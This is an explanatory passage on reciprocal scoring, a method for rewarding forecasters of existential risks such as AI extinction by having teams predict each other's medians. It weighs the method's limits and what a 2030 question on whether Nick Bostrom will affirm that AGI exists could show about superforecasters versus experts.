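Reciprocal scoring doesn't require an outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose randomly assigning very accurate forecasters to separate teams and rewarding each team for predicting the other's median. If one team's median estimate for some catastrophe by 2050 is 4%, members of the other team score best by predicting 4%. If they can't communicate with the first team and expect it to study the evidence carefully, their best prediction of its answer is their own best estimate of the truth. They learn their scores within days instead of decades.

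Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring a "silver standard", with real outcomes as the gold standard. They would trust it only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict things that researchers can check. They therefore suggest pairing each question that will take years to resolve with a reciprocal one. Reciprocal and ordinary scores correlated highly in short-range tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring has matched ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies.

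The incentive works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way of guessing what the other team will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for extinction from AI. Forecasters have little evidence to study, and they can start from the medians that the 2022 tournament published.

Teams that make the same mistake would also score well under reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance. Two teams of superforecasters would probably have predicted each other's forecasts almost perfectly, and a member who privately thought the chance was 20% would have lost points by saying so. The method can show that careful people agree, but not that they are right. Karger and colleagues are modest about how far ahead it helps, arguing that it would be worth having even if it improved forecasts only for the next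 one to five years.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did, which is hardly any reason to prefer the superforecasters.
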